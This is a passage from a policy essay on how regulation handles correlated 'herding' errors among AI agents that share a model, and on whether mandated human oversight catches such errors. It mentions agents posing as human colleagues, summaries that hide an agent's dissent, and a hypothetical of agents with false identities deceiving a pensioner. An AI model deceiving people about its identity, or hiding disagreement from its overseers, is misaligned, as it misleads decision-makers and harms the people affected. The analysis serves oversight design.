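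This rule addresses a real problem, because people in Yan and colleagues' group chats could barely tell agents from humans. The agents appeared as Kevin or Bob, and in an ordinary workplace discussion they would have to disclose that they were AI. The effect on decisions is less certain, because people may ignore a correct objection if they know it comes from an AI.

Disclosure also wouldn't tell the head of department that the three AI committee members all ran on the same model, which is the fact that matters most for herding. She would learn that they were AI, but she could still mistake their agreement for three independent opinions.

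Article 50 may not apply to a screening agent that only sends scores to a recruiter's database. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists direct communication with a person among the conditions for the duty. From December 2027, employers that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about candidates will have to tell them so. A candidate could then learn that twenty companies each used AI, but not that they all used the same agent.

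The disclosure rule for published text has a similar gap. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose the text's origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If twenty newspapers publish summaries from one model, and an editor at each approves them, the newspapers don't have to tell readers that the summaries share a source. The exception makes sense if editors check the facts. But if they approve summaries as readily as users of coding agents approve commands, the same error could appear in all twenty newspapers, and readers may think each newspaper confirmed it independently.

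California's 2018 bot disclosure law is narrower than the EU rule, which does not depend on an intention to deceive. As enacted, the California law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so influence a purchase or an election vote. It covers public-facing sites and apps, so it would not apply to a hidden agent in a private hiring discussion.

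### Manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Omnibus did not postpone this ban.

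Suppose a company gave ten agents false identities and had them pretend to agree independently, to persuade a pensioner to put her savings into a worthless investment. The ban would probably apply, because the company used deception and caused serious harm.

Most herding would not meet these conditions. If three agents agree because they misread the same CV, or a summary leaves out an agent's doubt by accident, nobody has used a manipulative technique. A designer who hides the doubt on purpose might be using a deceptive technique, but an authority would still have to show that it changed the overseer's decision and that significant harm was at least likely. Earlier experiments did not measure how hiding dissent affects overseers, so an authority would have little evidence to draw on.

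### Employment decisions and shared scores

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An employer may therefore not avoid the restriction just by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

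This reasoning is more relevant to the problem of a shared AI signal than anything in Article 14. If courts apply it to hiring, the company that scores a candidate for twenty employers could be legally responsible for a decision, even though a recruiter at each employer has the final say. The candidate could then challenge the score instead of twenty rejections. However, the judgment does not limit how many employers may use one score, and the regulation allows automated decisions in some circumstances, including with explicit consent.

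Experiments can partly answer whether an employer "draws strongly" on a score. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, most people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to its answer. If recruiters do the same with a screening score, their formal power to decide is weak evidence that they made the decision.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace its own judgment in hiring must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules count a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. An employer could say that the score is one factor among several and consider itself exempt, even if its recruiters nearly always follow the score.

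The audit compares how people of different sexes and ethnic groups fare. It does not measure how often recruiters accept a wrong score, or whether the same people are turned down everywhere. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If auditors also had a record of which applicants appear in more than one employer's data, they could check for repeated rejections, but the law does not require this.

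### Reliance on the same models in finance

Financial regulation deals more directly with shared dependence, though mainly with the risk that a supplier fails. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank must consider whether it would depend too heavily on a hard-to-replace supplier before it signs a contract for technology that supports an important function. EU supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly. The United Kingdom has a similar system for critical suppliers.

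These rules would help if a model provider went offline and many banks lost the same service. But banks can also herd while the service is working, if they all receive the same bad advice. In He's study of trading, stocks moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A backup supplier protects against an outage, but it reduces correlated errors only if a bank uses it alongside the main one and the two suppliers' models make different mistakes.

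Older American guidance describes the problem of correlated errors more precisely. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to consider their models' risks in aggregate as well as individually, including risks from shared assumptions, data or methods and from anything else that could affect several models at once. A bank that follows this advice would notice if three of its agents shared a model. It could not easily see whether its competitors used the same one, so only a supervisor with data from many banks could measure the dependence across the market.

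The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption suggests indicators that authorities could use to track dependence on particular providers. The case for monitoring rests mostly on surveys of firms and on reasoning about concentrated markets, since authorities have not identified a market crash that similar AI systems caused. Even on this evidence, monitoring is easier to justify than a limit on how many banks may use one model, because it costs less and would help authorities judge whether a limit is needed.

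### Whether mandated oversight can work

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and compares what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

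The hypothetical overseers described earlier, who left either 4% or 7% of decisions wrong, show how this could happen. If an employer would accept at most 5%, whether it should buy the system depends on how many errors the overseer catches. If nobody measures this, her presence can make a system seem acceptable when it isn't.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once a person is watching it.

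Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They argue that for oversight to be effective, organisations must choose and train overseers deliberately, give them enough time and information, and make sure that they can intervene. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature on an approval form is not enough.

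They also propose several layers of oversight. One person might check individual results as they appear, while others look for patterns over weeks and enforce the rules. This matters for herding because the head of department sees only one appointment, while someone who sees 500 could notice that the three agents almost never disagree, or that they make the same mistake in every department.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar and draws on existing research. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, but no trial showing that organisations using it catch more errors. Some evidence on single advisers supports their optimism, such as the experiments in which prompts to reflect reduced overreliance. This evidence does not show that training would protect people from several agents that agree.

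Green's remedy is closer to this reply than his criticism is. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He and the defenders of oversight therefore both need evidence of how well overseers perform. They differ mainly over what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green would make the agency wait to use the system until it had the evidence. The AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require anyone to test whether the actual overseers catch errors.

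Oversight may have value beyond catching errors, because a rejected candidate can ask a person for reasons. That benefit is small if the person can only repeat the agents' summary.

### Testing people and agents together

None of the rules above explicitly requires anyone to test a group of people and agents as a whole. The AI Act's duties apply to each AI system. If the hiring committee's agents came from three providers, each provider could test its own product without learning what happens when the agents see each other's votes. If one company sold all three agents as a single product, its tests would probably have to cover how they interact, but not necessarily how the committee's human members respond.

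The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that specify which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. The list has no separate code for groups of agents or for people working with them.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One advises developers to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" instead of the model alone. The principles are not binding, and the team they describe is essentially a clinician and a model. Applying the idea to a committee would also mean testing how members influence each other.

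Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, a change that would fit within the Act. Their proposal rests on legal analysis and on research that mostly concerns one person and one system. The delay in the standards was one reason for the Omnibus, but it also leaves time to add tests of groups.

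Such tests would need many more participants than ordinary usability tests. American guidance on medical devices recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, which can be enough to reveal a confusing button. If 15 overseers each face one planted error and about half catch it, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points. With 100 overseers, it is about 10 points. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, the margin of error for the low catch rate was about 2 points.

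A test of whole committees needs more participants, because members who influence each other do not give independent results. If each committee faces one planted error and makes one decision, 100 results require 100 committees. If each committee has three people and three agents, the test needs 300 people, plus another 300 for a comparison in which members vote without seeing the tally. An employer that fills one post a year could not run this test, but a company that sells the same committee software to hundreds of employers could.
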